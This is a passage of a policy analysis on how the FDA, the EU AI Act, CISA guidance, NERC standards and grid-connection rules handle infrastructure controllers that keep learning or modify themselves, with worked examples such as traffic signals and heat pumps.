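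The pass mark needs careful design. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could take the program from 95 per cent to 90 even though each one passed. Jean Feng and colleagues studied this kind of gradual decline in 2021 and called it "bio-creep". Comparing each version with the original avoids it. Repeated testing can also let useless updates through. If a company tries 20 useless updates and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

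The FDA's guidance allows for changes that software installs automatically, so a plan could in principle cover online learning. But each change must still be verified under the protocol before it takes effect, which favours periodic releases. A language-model agent that invents new tools or workflows would be much harder to cover, because its maker would have to describe changes that nobody has thought of yet.

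The same approach could work for infrastructure. A city might approve a traffic-signal controller on the condition that green lights last between 10 and 60 seconds, that nobody waits longer than two minutes, and that every retrained version passes the same set of simulated emergency tests. A safety filter could enforce the first two conditions between tests. The controller could then learn within those limits without making the approval meaningless.

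However, stored test cases are less informative about a controller that changes its own surroundings. A heartbeat program, by contrast, doesn't usually alter the heartbeats it will measure next. The invented route-guidance app became unstable at 625 users even though its code and learning rule hadn't changed, so a plan that covered only retraining would have missed the danger. The plan also needed to limit the number of users and require a new assessment before the app passed, say, 500. Infrastructure also generally has no equivalent of the FDA to review each controller before it goes on sale.

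### What counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

It is uncertain how many learning controllers fall into the Act's high-risk category. The Act defines safety components to include any whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover a controller that regulates voltage on a regional grid. But an explanatory recital describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or the public and are *not* necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in data centres. On that reading, a controller could fall outside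 the category because the grid cannot work without it. Recitals guide interpretation but do not override the articles, so regulators and courts may well prefer the broader reading.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers self-tuning controllers. The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, and excludes those that only follow rules written by people. A self-tuning controller such as EcoEléctrica's estimates a few numbers in an equation that an engineer wrote. A lawyer could argue that this is inference or that it is rule-following, so the form of self-modification with the longest record in working plants might fall outside the law.

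Aviation also falls mostly outside the EU's AI Act. Article 108 instead requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes certain aviation rules, and EASA responded with a proposal in November 2025.

The high-risk rules for infrastructure were due to apply from August 2026, but the 2026 Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027. As originally adopted, the Act exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. It does not specify whether ordinary learning counts as such a change. The answer could matter a great deal for a controller that an operator installs in 2027 and keeps for twenty years.

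### Planned learning and substantial modification

Once a controller counts as high-risk, its provider (usually the vendor) must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it or putting it into service. The Act then allows the controller to keep learning under certain conditions.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs a system later learns from. The signal controller that drove pedestrians to other streets would be an obvious case. Article 15 doesn't require the provider to prove that retraining will settle, and a vendor would find it hard to show how its controller will affect a competitor's.

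Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, including any that may indicate a risk or a substantial modification. Providers and operators must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs need not contain the model's parameters at each moment, so a company could comply and still be unable to reconstruct a decision by an online learner.

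Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, override it and stop it. This is easier for a day-ahead plan than for a controller that acts ten times a second. EASA similarly warns that in aviation "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if it was not planned for in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. The provider must also explain in the documentation how the system will stay compliant as it changes.

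For the traffic signals, the provider's documentation might allow the controller to learn green times between 10 and 60 seconds, with no wait longer than two minutes.

| What happens | Is a new assessment needed? |
|---|---|
| The controller learns to lengthen one green light from 30 to 45 seconds | No, the provider planned for this |
| An update lets some pedestrians wait ten minutes, and they start crossing on red | Probably, because nobody planned for it and it may affect compliance |
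| The city uses the same controller to decide which junctions to close during a flood | Probably, because its purpose has changed |
| The controller replaces its own learning rule | Probably, unless the documentation covered this and showed how the system would stay compliant |

The main open question is how precise the description must be. No provider can list the future values of a million parameters, so it will have to describe limits on the system's behaviour. Accepting a description as vague as "the system will improve its timings" would let almost any learning count as planned, while requiring an entry for every new timing would make online learning impossible in practice. The Act instructs the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which could narrow the range between these extremes.

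For infrastructure, the provider carries out the assessment through internal checks, with no outside body involved. This means the company that wrote the learning rule also judges whether its limits are good enough before the controller goes into service. Authorities can inspect the documentation afterwards and fine companies that break the law. If an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days of becoming aware of it.

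### Voluntary advice for operational technology

The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 deals more directly with industrial controllers than the AI Act does. The agencies warn that changes to a production process can cause a model to drift. They advise owners to define a known good state and thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff know when to do maintenance or restore a backup.

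The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice. If AI updates control logic (the instructions that determine how equipment responds), the guidance advises owners to use safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state to create points where a person can intervene.

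For example, an AI system might revise the start-up sequence of a pumping station. The owner could require an operator to approve the new sequence before the station moves from standby to running. The system could also pause for the operator's instructions if the pressure passed a set level or two gauges gave conflicting readings. These checks are practical because a start-up takes minutes. They would do little for a voltage controller that rewrites its response from one second to the next, which needs an automatic limit instead.

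The agencies also advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. They want failsafes that revert to conventional automation or manual control, and incident plans that include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI. They leave the thresholds to each owner, which is sensible given how much plants differ, but two owners could follow the same advice and end up with very different protection.

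The guidance advises owners to keep refining their models with new operational data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. This advice suits periodic retraining much better than online learning. The agencies are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

The document's guidance is voluntary and doesn't create or change any requirements. Owners with enough bargaining power can give parts of it legal force by writing them into contracts. For example, a contract could give the owner the right to switch off a product's AI features.

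The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted in February that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its announcement includes no probability or method, and Gartner sells advice on the risks it describes, so the forecast is weak evidence about how likely such a failure is. The forecast also concerns misconfiguration, not self-modification. Gartner analyst Wam Voster's examples are a flawed update script and a misplaced decimal, either of which could disable a frozen model. Gartner recommends precautions that apply to both problems, including an override for authorised operators, a digital twin for testing changes, and real-time monitoring with rollback.

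### What the grid's own rules cover

The mandatory reliability rules for electricity were written for equipment that changes only when people change it. In the United States and much of Canada, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets standards for the high-voltage grid. NERC has discussed AI in control rooms mainly as an aid to human operators, and does not appear to have a standard specifically for controllers that learn.

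The closest existing rule is CIP-010, a cybersecurity standard for the more important computer systems on the grid. A utility must keep a baseline record of each system's operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. It must authorise and document changes from that baseline and, for the most critical systems, check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

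A vendor's new software release changes the baseline. It is less clear whether new parameters in a learned model do, because the standard lists software but not what the software has learned. If new parameters count as a change, a controller that updates every five minutes would make 10,080 changes between consecutive 35-day checks, and staff would have to authorise each one. If they do not count, the controller's policy could change completely without appearing in the record. The standard also requires checking whether a change weakens security, which is different from checking whether the controller still does its job well.

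Other NERC standards require certified human operators in the main control rooms. This requirement helps keep AI in an advisory role there, but it doesn't cover what a local device may learn.

### Which kinds of change each regime covers

Approval procedures work best for periodic retraining, because each retraining produces a release to examine. They are less certain to work as the controller changes more often or more deeply.

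| Degree of change | Aviation | FDA change plan | EU AI Act, if high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or scheduled settings | Ordinary certification | Rarely needed | Often outside the Act, because people wrote the rules |
| Self-tuning parameters | Unclear whether this counts as learning AI | Possible within stated bounds | Unclear whether this counts as AI |
| Periodic retraining | Each version needs assurance | Well suited | Planned changes allowed; substantial ones need reassessment |
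| Online learning | No established route to approval | Possible in principle, but testing must keep up | Allowed within changes fixed in advance |
| Rewriting of code or structure | No established route to approval | Very hard to describe beforehand | Probably needs reassessment unless fully planned |

Refusing to approve online learning gives aviation the most protection against untested changes, but it slows adaptation. That is reasonable for aircraft, whose physics changes little from year to year. A fixed model is a greater drawback for a local grid that is gaining solar panels and electric cars. For such a grid, approving a range of behaviour in advance seems better, provided that a filter enforces the range and someone other than the vendor checks it.

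### Household devices that matter only together

These regimes largely don't cover home thermostats, batteries and chargers. The AI Act's high-risk rules probably do not apply to a thermostat that schedules a household's heating, because it isn't obviously a safety component of the heating supply. A faulty schedule leaves one family cold, which ordinary consumer law can deal with. NERC's standards generally cover equipment connected at 100,000 volts or more, while homes connect at a few hundred volts at most.

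The thresholds also apply to individual installations. Under NERC's cybersecurity rules, power stations of 1,500 megawatts or more at one site face stricter requirements than smaller ones. Together, 300,000 heat pumps drawing 5 kilowatts each also use 1,500 megawatts. One company's nightly update could change how they all run, but each heat pump is far below the threshold, and the company may own no grid equipment.

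Regulators can deal with systems that keep learning by making rules about how devices connect to the grid and respond, whatever software they run. Germany eventually did so for its solar inverters, and in 2023 ACER, the agency for the EU's energy regulators, recommended extending European grid-connection rules to electric cars and heat pumps.

Great Britain already has a rule of this kind for car chargers. Since 2022, new home and workplace chargers have had to add a random delay, normally of up to ten minutes, when they start charging or change their power in response to a price or signal. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each start at once, demand jumps by 700 megawatts. With the delay, it rises by about 70 megawatts a minute, which gives power stations and batteries time to respond. The rule works for a fixed timer, a frozen model or an online learner, and nobody has to reassess it when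 the software changes. But, as with the heat pumps, a short delay does not stop devices from running together if they are all scheduled for the same hour.
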